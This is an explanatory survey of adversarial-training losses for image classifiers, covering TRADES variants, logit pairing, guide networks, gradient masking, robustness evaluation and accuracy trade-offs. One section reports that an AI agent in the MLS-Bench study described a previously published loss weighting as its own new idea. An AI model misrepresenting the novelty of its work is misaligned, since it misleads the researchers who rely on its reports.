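½ · ( 1 + tanh(5 · (1 − 2κ/T)) )

where κ is the number of attack steps needed to fool the network and T is the maximum. With T = 10, an image that fails after three steps has a weight of 0.98, and one that lasts seven steps has a weight of 0.02. On CIFAR-10, GAIR-AT is almost nine points ahead of every other method in the table under PGD and last under AutoAttack, a gap that points to a failed attack and not a robust network.

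Weighting training examples seems safer with a TRADES loss. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) tested margin-based weights, a method called MAIL, with both kinds of loss on a ResNet-18. With the PGD-AT loss, accuracy fell from 55.25% under PGD to 44.22% under AutoAttack. With the TRADES loss, it fell only from 54.84% to 49.90%.

### A confidence-weighted loss from an AI agent

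Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, tested whether AI agents can invent machine-learning methods. One of the 140 tasks let an agent rewrite the adversarial training procedure while the data, architectures, optimiser and evaluation stayed fixed. The language model Qwen 3.6 Plus proposed "Robust Focal TRADES":

CE(y, p) + (1 − q_y) · CE(y, q) + 6 · (1 − q_y) · KL(p‖q)

Among the submissions of five models, this loss performed worst on MNIST and best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the weighting helps on harder problems with many classes and destabilises the easy one. But the loss also adds cross-entropy, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of the weighting, and ranking first among five agents does not show that the loss improves on TRADES. Across the benchmark's eight tasks on trustworthy learning, Qwen's final submissions averaged 31.2 points,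 compared with 45.6 for the best human baselines.

In its notes, the agent describes the weight as a new generalisation of MART, but ARoW used the same factor on the KL term in 2022. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that agents mostly recombine known components and describe the result as new.

### A separate clean network as the target

A second network can supply a better target. In 2021, Cui, Liu and colleagues, in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, trained a small guide network on clean images alongside the robust one. With g(x) for the guide's logits and w(x′) for the robust network's logits on the perturbed image, the loss of their method, LBGAT, is

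‖w(x′) − g(x)‖² + CE( y, softmax(g(x)) )

with the squared error averaged over classes. Only the guide sees the label directly. The squared error also trains the guide, so its logits can shift towards ones that the robust network is able to reproduce. Optionally, the usual KL term between the robust network's own predictions joins the loss with weight β.

If the guide in the example correctly predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and both networks give the third class a logit of zero, the gradient on the true class's perturbed logit is −0.37, so training now raises that logit. This correction depends on the guide being right, which is more likely because the guide never has to classify attacked images. The guide's mistakes may also be more useful. Cui and colleagues argue that an ordinary network might understandably confuse a dog with a cat, while an attack can make a network mistake a dog for a truck.

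They used a WRN-34-10 as the robust network and a ResNet-18 as the guide.

| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 52.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | LBGAT | 88.22% | 57.55% | 52.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | LBGAT with KL term, β = 6 | 81.98% | 57.78% | 53.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES, β = 6 | 56.50% | 30.93% | 26.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | LBGAT | 70.03% | 33.01% | 27.05% |
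| CIFAR-100 | LBGAT with KL term, β = 6 | 60.43% | 35.50% | 29.34% |

Without the KL term, LBGAT mainly improves clean accuracy, by 3.30 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.53 on CIFAR-100. Its robustness gains of 0.94 and 2.08 points under PGD shrink to about 0.2 under AutoAttack. With the KL term, the robustness gain on CIFAR-100 is 4.57 points under PGD and 2.47 under AutoAttack.

Even those 2.47 points depend on a weak baseline. Yang and colleagues' TRADES network, which has the same architecture, reaches 62.23% clean accuracy and 29.07% under AutoAttack, nearly matching LBGAT's robustness with higher clean accuracy. LBGAT also improves with a stronger recipe. On RobustBench, a version that perturbs the weights during training reaches 62.99% clean accuracy and 31.20% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100. Both figures lie between those of the strengthened KL baseline and those of Improved KL, which uses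 class-averaged weights.

Three ablations help to explain the method:

- **Squared error or KL.** Replacing the squared error with KL divergence lowered accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 57.55% to 56.10%. Cui and colleagues did not repeat this test with AutoAttack.
- **Adding the label.** An extra cross-entropy term on the robust network lowered PGD accuracy to 55.50%, so the guide's logits seem to be a better target than the hard label.
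- **Sharing weights.** When the two networks shared their convolution weights and kept only separate batch normalisation, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 27.05% to 24.02%.

Helper-based training (HAT) keeps the TRADES loss and adds a third copy of each image, perturbed twice as far as x′ in the same direction. It labels this copy with the class that a normally trained network predicts for x′. This is meant to stop the decision boundary from moving further away than necessary. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, HAT beat TRADES on CIFAR-10 by 0.32 points under AutoAttack and 1.12 points in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it gained 0.35 points under AutoAttack but lost 1.81 points in clean accuracy.

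### Softened self-predictions

A network's own clean prediction can also serve as the target if it is corrected with the label. In the example, a target that is half label and half clean prediction is (0.6, 0.35, 0.05). The gradient on the true class's perturbed logit is then 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so training raises that logit instead of lowering it. A label share of one quarter is enough to keep the logit from being lowered.

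Annealing self-distillation (2024) builds such a target from a copy of the network whose weights are a running average over training. It softens the copy's prediction with a temperature that falls during training, then mixes in the label. Averaging makes the target steadier than the current network's prediction, and softening preserves information about which classes resemble each other. An earlier method, SAT, had a similar aim. According to *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023), it adjusts each example's one-hot label in every epoch to keep the network from overfitting erroneous features.

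GPT-5.4's submission to MLS-Bench was also of this kind. Its target moves between the label and the clean prediction depending on the network's confidence, and the method gives more weight to low-margin images. Lyu and colleagues judged it the most distinctive of the five methods, but it ranked below Qwen's loss on both CIFAR datasets.

### Two networks trained together

D2R, short for "dual regularization", extends LBGAT. Liu and colleagues found that a guide trained together with the robust network gave better PGD robustness than a pretrained guide of the same size, and they kept the squared error between logits. They then added two terms. With g and f for the predictions of the guide and the robust network, these are

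a · KL( g(x) ‖ f(x′) ) + b · | KL( f(x) ‖ g(x) ) − KL( g(x) ‖ f(x) ) |

The first term pulls the perturbed prediction towards the guide's clean prediction. The second is meant to align the two networks' clean predictions, but it penalises only the difference between the two directions of KL. If the guide predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the robust network predicts (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the KL divergence is 0.626 in both directions, so the penalty is zero even though the networks predict different classes.

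They also changed the attack, which now maximises the divergence between the robust network's perturbed prediction and the guide's clean prediction. When the robust network is wrong and the guide is right, this attack pushes the robust network's prediction away from the correct answer, whereas the TRADES attack might push it towards the correct answer.

The ablation on CIFAR-10, again with a WRN-34-10, separates the changes.

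| Setting | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 1 | 88.35% | 54.28% | 52.80% |
| a = 30, b = 1 | 85.87% | 56.83% | 53.87% |
| a = 30, b = 20 | 86.00% | 56.88% | 54.04% |
| a = 30, b = 20, new attack | 85.68% | 57.22% | 54.65% |

The KL term raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.07 points and lowers clean accuracy by 2.48 points, much as raising β does in TRADES. Making the clean penalty 20 times stronger adds only 0.17 points, as one would expect from its formula. The new attack adds 0.61 points.

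Liu and colleagues list LBGAT at 52.23% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, below the 52.86% in the LBGAT paper, so the full method's gain over LBGAT is between 1.79 and 2.42 points. On CIFAR-100 the gain is 0.28 points, with 1.08 points more clean accuracy. The full method is barely ahead of the well-trained TRADES baseline of Yang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 (54.65% against 54.31%), and it trails ARoW in both clean and robust accuracy. These comparisons are rough because the training recipes differ, but they give little reason to think that the second network is necessary.

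### Comparing features instead of predictions

In 2019, before AutoAttack existed, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, observed that attacks move an image's internal features towards those of the wrong class. They responded with a triplet loss, which compares three images at a time: the perturbed image x′, a clean image x⁺ of the same class, and a clean image x⁻ of another class. With h for the features in the next-to-last layer, they added to the PGD-AT loss a multiple of

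max( 0, D(h(x′), h(x⁺)) − D(h(x′), h(x⁻)) + m )

and a small penalty on the size of the features. D is one minus the absolute cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, and m is a margin. If the distances are 0.5 to the same class and 0.3 to the other class, and m = 0.1, the loss is 0.3. It reaches zero once the other class is at least 0.1 further away than the true class. The labels decide which images to pull together, so a wrong clean prediction does not turn the target into the wrong class.

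The choice of x⁻ matters because most images of other classes are already far away and contribute no gradient. Mao and colleagues used the nearest such image in the current batch. The CIFAR-10 results below include adversarial logit pairing, an older method that matches the clean and perturbed logits of one network.

| Method | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | 20-step PGD, 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
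| PGD-AT | 87.14% | 45.72% | 45.21% |
| Logit pairing | 89.79% | 48.50% | 45.98% |
| Triplet loss, random x⁻ | 81.02% | 49.94% | 45.55% |
| Triplet loss, nearest x⁻ | 86.21% | 51.59% | 50.03% |

Restarting the attack removes most of the gain from logit pairing and nearly all of the gain from the triplet loss with random negatives. When the triplet loss uses the nearest negatives, its lead over PGD-AT falls only from 5.87 to 4.82 points. Testing with restarts gives stronger evidence than a single PGD run, but it does not replace the other attacks in AutoAttack.

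The feature penalty of Waseda and colleagues needs no negative examples. With separate batch normalisation, its target comes from a classifier that shares most of its weights with the robust one. The weight-sharing version of LBGAT has a similar design and did worse than the version with two full networks, so taking the target from a fully separate network might improve feature matching too.

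## Can a consistency term make a model look more robust than it is?

Yes, because training can lower a consistency term either by removing the adversarial examples near an image or by making them harder for the attack to find, and only the first makes the network robust. Adversarial logit pairing, an early method with such a term, lost most of its reported ImageNet robustness under longer attacks. TRADES loses much less robustness under stronger attacks in its usual settings, but with a small β some training runs produce a network whose accuracy under PGD is almost three times its accuracy under AutoAttack.

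### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, wanted to extend adversarial training from small images to ImageNet. Their loss is

J + λ · ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

where J is the cross-entropy on a mixture of clean and attacked images, and z gives the logits. Unlike TRADES, the method compares logits instead of probabilities, and its attack works on the label loss instead of the consistency term.

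On ImageNet, the reported accuracy under targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255 was 27.9% with logit pairing and 3.9% with the same mixture of clean and adversarial training examples but no pairing. The attacks took at most ten steps, each changing a pixel value by at most 2/255, so a pixel that started at one edge of the budget could not reach the other, which would take 16 such steps.

Kannan and colleagues also compared their logit pairing term with the KL penalty from virtual adversarial training. On MNIST, the KL penalty improved on plain adversarial training, but logit pairing did better across several settings, whichever direction of KL they used. They suggested that KL's gradients may saturate, or that logit pairing may benefit from penalising a shift common to all the logits, which KL ignores. This looks like early evidence for using a logit distance instead of KL, but it is weak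 evidence without tests against stronger attacks.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released ImageNet model. Raising the number of PGD steps from the code's default of 20 to 100 cut its accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model predicted the attacker's chosen wrong class on 98.6% of images. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures, including the 27.9%, came from different, unreleased models.

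In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested more versions of the method, including the mixed training that Kannan and colleagues recommended. The next table compares PGD at its default settings with their strongest PGD attack, which used 200 steps and 10,000 restarts on MNIST, and 400 steps and 100 restarts on the other datasets. "Half" and "full" mean that half or all of the training images were adversarial. The budget is 0.3 for MNIST and 16/255 for the others.

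| Dataset | Training | Default PGD | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Half | 95.6% | 88.2% |
| MNIST | Half, with pairing | 97.2% | 89.9% |
| MNIST | Full | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| MNIST | Full, with pairing | 96.6% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Half | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Half, with pairing | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Released pairing model | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Half | 25.1% | 9.4% |
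| Tiny ImageNet | Half, with pairing | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Full | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Full, with pairing | 25.4% | 16.5% |

The released Tiny ImageNet model falls from first in its group under the default attack to last under the strongest. Logit pairing still raises robust accuracy when half the training images are adversarial, by 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet. When all the training images are adversarial, it raises robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by 0.2 points but lowers clean accuracy there by 4.2, and it lowers robust accuracy on MNIST. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so differences of a point or two could be chance. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gains are real or would disappear under a still stronger attack.

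### How matching outputs can hide adversarial examples

A consistency term penalises the network only at the points that the training attack reaches. If the loss surface around an image is bumpy, the attack can get stuck at a local maximum where the prediction has hardly changed. The term is then small even if another perturbation within the budget would change the predicted class.

A one-dimensional example shows how. Suppose there are two classes and the attacker can raise one pixel's value by up to 8 levels. The margin is the true class's logit minus the other class's, so the predicted label flips when the margin falls below zero.

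| Levels added | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, smooth network | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Margin, bumpy network | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Both networks have their boundary at 7 levels, so they are equally vulnerable. On the smooth network, an attack that starts just beside the clean image and moves one level at a time goes straight to the edge of the budget and flips the label. On the bumpy network, the slope reverses at 2 levels, so the same attack steps past that point and back again until it runs out of steps. The KL divergence it finds there is below 0.01, while the true maximum is 0.57. A restart from anywhere beyond 3 levels would find the flip.

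Engstrom and colleagues found a similar pattern when they plotted the loss surface around test images. Logit pairing sometimes made the surface bumpier and lowered the loss close to the image. Attacks needed more steps to succeed, but at the full budget the network trained with logit pairing was no more robust than an ordinary one. Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD from 10,000 starting points per image and found that, for some images, only a few of those points led to an adversarial example.

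Training can also lower a consistency term by shrinking the logits. Dividing every logit by ten changes no decision, but it divides the squared distance between logits by 100. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) analyses logit pairing in this way, by factoring a shared scale out of the logits. KL divergence has the same weakness, as the running example shows:

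| | Original logits | Logits divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prediction | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.37, 0.33, 0.30) |
| Perturbed prediction | (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) | (0.346, 0.353, 0.301) |
| Squared logit distance | 1.153 | 0.012 |
| KL divergence | 0.208 | 0.002 |
| TRADES loss, β = 6 | 1.608 | 1.007 |

The attack flips the label in both columns, but the TRADES loss is over a third lower in the second. A falling loss is therefore poor evidence that a model is becoming more robust.

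Two lower-compute methods from the logit pairing paper can make a model look much more robust than it is. Clean logit pairing matches the logits of two random clean images, usually from different classes, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Both train with random noise rather than attacked images. On MNIST, Mosbach and colleagues measured accuracy of 62.4% for clean pairing and 70.6% for squeezing under default PGD, but 4.1% and 5.0% under their strongest attack.

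Very large logits can also weaken an attack. If the true class's probability is so close to 1 that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this in a CIFAR-10 network that kept 79.67% accuracy under their cross-entropy attack but only 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. Dividing the network's logits by a constant before attacking made ordinary PGD much more effective.

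### Unstable TRADES runs

Li and colleagues (2024) found that TRADES can also produce masked gradients, depending on the random seed. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with β = 3 and compared its accuracy under ten-step PGD and AutoAttack.

| Run | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 24.4% | 20.3% | 4.1 points |
| Another seed | 28.7% | 10.4% | 18.3 points |

The second network scores 4.3 points higher than the first under PGD but 9.9 points lower under AutoAttack. Anyone who used PGD to choose between seeds, or between checkpoints of the same run, could therefore pick the less robust one.

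The problem was common at low β. With a batch size of 256, it appeared in all ten runs at β = 1, seven of ten at β = 3 and none of ten at β = 6. The result at β = 6 is reassuring but doesn't rule out occasional failures, since even with a failure rate of 26%, ten runs would all succeed about 5% of the time.

Li and colleagues diagnose gradient masking, partly from a score called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For an attacked image x′ with loss gradient g, the score is

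ε · ‖g‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x, g⟩

The score is the largest increase in loss that a linear approximation allows within the budget, minus the part of that increase the attack has already achieved. A score of zero means the attack has converged. Take two pixel values, a budget of 8 levels and a loss gradient of (0.02, −0.01). If the attack has moved the pixels by (8, −8), the score is 0.24 − 0.24 = 0. If it has moved them by (8, 8), the score is 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16, because the second pixel is at the wrong edge. High scores during training mean the attack keeps stopping at points where the gradient still points elsewhere, as it does on a bumpy loss surface.

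Some unstable runs returned to normal on their own, which suggested a repair. Li and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the training inputs when the score exceeds a threshold. They also recommend changing the settings or retraining. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, lists the noise as a remedy applied during training and treats gradient masking in general as an unsettled problem.

The failure was rare on CIFAR-10, and only β = 1 failed when the learning rate decayed during training. The usual TRADES recipe, with β = 6 and a decaying learning rate, avoids the conditions in which Li and colleagues saw most failures. This reconciles their result with *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, where TRADES with β = 6 converged on random CIFAR-10 labels. The results most likely to overstate robustness are those for low β on datasets with many classes, especially if researchers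 tested only with PGD.

### Attacks on KL divergence and attacks on the label

The label-free KL attack used in TRADES training is much too weak to test robustness. Fakorede and colleagues, whose regulariser rewards a clear margin on the perturbed image, measured this using three versions of 20-step PGD with different objectives. They tested ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and the perturbation budget was 0.031.

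| What the attack optimises | PGD-AT network | TRADES network |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with the true label | 52.78% | 52.82% |
| KL divergence from the clean prediction | 68.03% | 68.87% |
| Their standard-deviation measure | 53.95% | 54.32% |

The TRADES network has 82.65% clean accuracy. The cross-entropy attack lowers this by 29.8 points, and the KL attack by only 13.8. The KL attack is also the weaker of the two against the PGD-AT network, which never trained on KL divergence, so the weakness comes from the attack rather than from one kind of network. The standard-deviation attack also avoids cross-entropy, but it uses the label and is nearly as strong as the cross-entropy attack, so using the label seems to matter more than the exact formula.

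The largest change in KL divergence need not be harmful. The initial noise makes this problem worse because it largely determines whether the attack first moves towards the decision boundary or away from it. Along a single line, an attack that starts on the side away from the boundary would have to pass back through zero divergence to reach it, which gradient ascent does not do. With 3,072 pixel values there are other routes, but many attacks probably still end where the model is more confident than on the clean input.

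Likewise, if a paper trains with a new distance between predictions and then tests with an attack that maximises that distance, the robust accuracy it reports may be far too high.

### The original TRADES model under AutoAttack

The 2019 TRADES network's accuracy drops only modestly under AutoAttack, the harder test. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.61% under 20-step PGD, and Croce and Hein measured 53.08% for the same network under AutoAttack. The last five rows of the table are their results.

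| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43% |
| Automatic step size, cross-entropy | 55.28% |
| Automatic step size, targeted logit ratio | 53.10% |
| FAB, targeted | 53.45% |
| Square Attack, no gradients | 59.43% |
| All four AutoAttack attacks | 53.08% |

Using fifty times as many PGD steps lowered the measured robust accuracy by 0.18 points, and replacing the fixed step size lowered it by another 1.15. Changing the attack's objective from cross-entropy to the targeted logit ratio lowered it the most, by 2.18 points. Adding steps alone would therefore have left most of the overestimate in place.

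The 3.53-point drop does not seem to come from gradient masking. Square Attack is weaker than every gradient attack in the table, and the two strongest attacks, which work differently, give results within 0.35 points of each other. The published PGD-AT figure also fell by 3.00 points under AutoAttack, so TRADES's lead shrank only from 9.57 to 9.04 points.

Zhang and colleagues had tried four other attacks on this network, but all were weaker than PGD, so the extra attacks did not lower its measured robustness. A momentum version left 57.95% accuracy, DeepFool 61.38%, and the L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner attacks more than 81%.

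### How to test a new distance

Carlini and colleagues advise researchers who propose a defence to try as hard as they can to break it, because standard attacks with default settings were tuned on older defences. For a new consistency term, that advice leads to the following steps:

1. **Fix the budget and check it.** Confirm that every attacked image is within the budget and has valid pixel values. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, had to correct an earlier version of their results because a bug had made the perturbations ten times too large.
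2. **Attack the label.** Run PGD on the cross-entropy and on a loss based on differences between logits. In Croce and Hein's tests on 43 networks, average robust accuracy was 54.00% with the first and 48.53% with the second. An attack on the new distance can be a useful extra, but count an image as robust only if its label survives all the attacks.
3. **Increase the steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling.** Try several step sizes too. Logit squeezing on MNIST had 70.6% accuracy with 40 small steps, 39.0% with 200 larger ones and 5.0% with 10,000 restarts. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) gives an example of a good result, with accuracy levelling off between 500 and 1,000 steps.
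4. **Add an attack without gradients.** Square Attack is the usual choice, and the full AutoAttack includes it. Perturbations transferred from another robust network are a further check.
5. **Design an attack for the particular defence.** If predictions involve randomness, for instance, average the gradient over many random draws. Such adaptive attacks cut the CIFAR-10 accuracy of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence from 62% to 11%, although it had seemed to withstand several strong standard attacks.
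6. **Train several seeds at every β and report each one.** If a third of runs fail, three seeds will miss the problem 30% of the time and ten seeds about 2%. Choose checkpoints with a strong attack on held-out images, or at least check the chosen ones with AutoAttack.

Methods other than TRADES can also be unstable between seeds. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports that its single-step method avoids catastrophic overfitting in only about half of runs without its safeguard. With the safeguard, all four CIFAR-10 runs avoided it, averaging 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 0.20 points. FAB and Square Attack found no adversarial examples that the two PGD-based attacks had missed, which is further evidence against gradient masking.

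These test results can also reveal masking. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists the usual expectations, and the next table shows them beside the warning signs.

| Comparison | Expected result | Sign of masking |
|---|---|---|
| One step and many steps | Many steps are stronger | One step is stronger |
| With and without gradients | Gradient attacks are stronger | The gradient-free attack is stronger |
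| More steps | Attacks succeed more often, then level off | No improvement while other attacks do much better |
| Larger budget | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays the same |
| Unlimited budget | Accuracy reaches zero | Some images survive |

*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) applies several of these checks to a network that both classifies and generates images. The network's accuracy falls as the budget grows, multi-step attacks are stronger than single-step ones, and averaging over randomness does not weaken the attack. The paper also reports each AutoAttack component separately, which makes it easy to spot a gradient-free attack that does unusually well.

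No single sign settles whether a model is less robust than it looks. Against logit squeezing on MNIST, the gradient-free attack SPSA left 54.1% accuracy. That was lower than under default PGD, which is a warning sign, but higher than under 200-step PGD, so comparing SPSA only with the longer attack would have missed the problem. The true accuracy under attack was at most 5.0%.

A gradient-free attack that beats gradient attacks does not always indicate gradient masking. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network whose robust accuracy is provably at least 93.32%. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 93.97%, while the best gradient attack reduced it only to 94.88%, so the gradient attack overestimated robust accuracy by at most 1.56 points. A lead of about one point is a reason to try a stronger gradient attack, but not enough to conclude that gradients are masked. A lead of about twenty points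 is stronger evidence of masking, as on one CIFAR-10 defence where Square Attack left 20.44% accuracy, PGD on the cross-entropy left 39.99%, and the full AutoAttack left 18.50%.

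## How much accuracy does robustness cost, and how much does the loss decide?

In 2019, training a CIFAR-10 network with TRADES to make it robust lowered its clean accuracy by about ten points. Zhang and colleagues measured 95.29% for an ordinarily trained WRN-34-10 and 84.92% for the same architecture trained with β = 6. The leading network on RobustBench now has 93.68% clean accuracy and is far more robust than the 2019 TRADES network. Most of this progress came from larger networks and more training images, while changing the divergence usually adds less than one point of robust accuracy.

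### What β does

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at ten values of β and tested them using 20-step PGD with perturbations of up to 0.031. The last column below shows the robust accuracy gained since the previous row divided by the clean accuracy lost.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points gained per point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 6.4 |
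| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 0.3 |

As β increases, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18.15 points of robust accuracy and removes 4.30 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 1 to 5 adds 5.96 and removes 5.29. At still higher values robust accuracy can fall, as in the FAIT experiments, where the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES peaked at β = 9. Robust accuracy at low β may also be overstated, because TRADES sometimes masks gradients there and this sweep used only PGD.

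The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy depends on the task and the network. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, the same increase in β from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points. On CIFAR-10, the larger WRN-34-10 gained 7.47 points of robust accuracy and lost 3.72 points of clean accuracy when β rose from 1 to 6. Its robust gain per point of clean accuracy lost was almost twice that of the ResNet-18 when β rose from 1 to 5.

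With a WRN-28-10, squared error and a million generated images, Pang and colleagues found a much flatter curve.

| β | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.28 ± 0.15% | 60.13 ± 0.21% |
| 3 | 88.60 ± 0.13% | 60.89 ± 0.09% |
| 4 | 87.89 ± 0.19% | 61.11 ± 0.27% |
| 5 | 87.19 ± 0.20% | 61.05 ± 0.11% |
| 6 | 86.64 ± 0.13% | 60.78 ± 0.16% |

Robust accuracy varies by only 0.98 points across this range, and raising β from 4 to 6 lowers both clean and robust accuracy. The small variation is more likely due to the extra images and the larger network than to squared error. In the KL experiments with a million generated images described earlier, lowering β from 6 to 3 reduced robust accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.20 points.

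### Choosing β from the curve

One can choose β by training networks at several values, measuring clean and robust accuracy on held-out images, and dropping any value that another beats on both. In the second table, β = 4 beats 5 and 6 on both, although its lead over 5 under AutoAttack is within the noise.

The choice among the remaining values depends on how often attacks will happen. If attackers alter a share a of the inputs, overall accuracy is

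(1 − a) · clean accuracy + a · robust accuracy

The next table gives the value of β that maximises this figure, out of those tested.

| Share of inputs under attack | ResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 with generated images |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.2 | 2 |
| 50% | 3 | 3 |
| 75% | 4 | 3 |
| 100% | 5 | 4 |

Raising β improves overall accuracy only if a, the share of inputs that attackers alter, exceeds the clean accuracy lost divided by the sum of that loss and the robust accuracy gained. For the ResNet-18, going from β = 4 to β = 5 loses 1.18 points of clean accuracy and gains 0.39 points of robust accuracy, so it helps only if attackers alter more than 75% of the inputs. Overall accuracy changes little near the best β. At a = 50%, β = 2 and β = 3 differ by less than 0.03 points, so a fine search wastes computing time. As shown earlier, the chosen β does not carry over to another divergence.

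### Examples in which the cost is unavoidable

Zhang and colleagues' striped example, described earlier, shows that a trade-off can exist. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, they form ten stripes, with inputs from 0 to 0.1 negative, those from 0.1 to 0.2 positive, and so on.

An input of 0.13 is positive, but an attacker can move it to 0.09 or 0.21, where the correct label is negative. Between the perfectly accurate classifier and the one that always answers "positive" are classifiers that follow the true labels in the first few stripes and answer "positive" everywhere else:

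| Stripes labelled correctly from the left | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100% | 0% |
| First six, then always "positive" | 80% | 20% |
| None, always "positive" | 50% | 50% |

Each additional point of robust accuracy lowers clean accuracy by exactly one point. Changing β moves the solution along this line, with the TRADES objective tending towards the first row as β approaches zero and towards the last row as β grows.

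No amount of data helps here, because the attacker can change an input enough to change its correct label. SCORE lets the correct label change with the input, so the first classifier would make no errors under it.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) discusses another example, from Tsipras and colleagues, in which one feature usually gives the right label and many others are each weakly related to it. For instance, the first feature might be 1 or −1 and be right 95% of the time, while a thousand others have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. The average of the weak features identifies the class 99.9% of the time, but an attacker can reverse the answer by shifting each of them by 0.2. A classifier can therefore have either 95% accuracy that survives the attack or 99.9% accuracy that does not. The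 example depends on overlapping classes, since any combination of the weak features can occur in either class.

### The cost of having too few images

A trade-off can also appear when a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* shows this for linear regression with noise-free training values. A small example shows how adding correct data can do harm.

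Suppose y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃, with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0. The only training input is (0, 0, 1), which determines θ₃ but not θ₁ or θ₂. Many solutions fit, and the learner takes the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, so it sets its estimates of θ₁ and θ₂ to zero.

If we add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct value of 1, the smallest solution that fits has θ₁ = θ₂ = 0.5. The estimate of θ₁ improves, but θ₂, which was exactly right, is now off by 0.5. If test inputs have variance 1 along x₁ and 10 along x₂, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. A third input, such as (1, 0, 0), would determine every coefficient and bring the error to zero.

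Adversarial training adds correctly labelled points in a similar way, and a network with too few images may fit these points but capture the broader pattern less well. The theory assumes that perturbations never change the correct answer, that the model can represent the true function, and that it has more parameters than the data can determine. Deep networks meet the last two assumptions reasonably well, though they are not linear.

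If this account is right, more data should reduce the drop in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the paper finds that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrinks as the number of labelled images grows. It also proves that robust self-training, which labels extra images with a normally trained network, removes the trade-off in the linear case, given unlimited unlabelled inputs. Its experiments used a WRN-28-10, 500,000 unlabelled images and a 20-step gradient attack at 8/255.

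| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD-AT | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Consistency term alone on the extra images | Yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Self-training with PGD-AT | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

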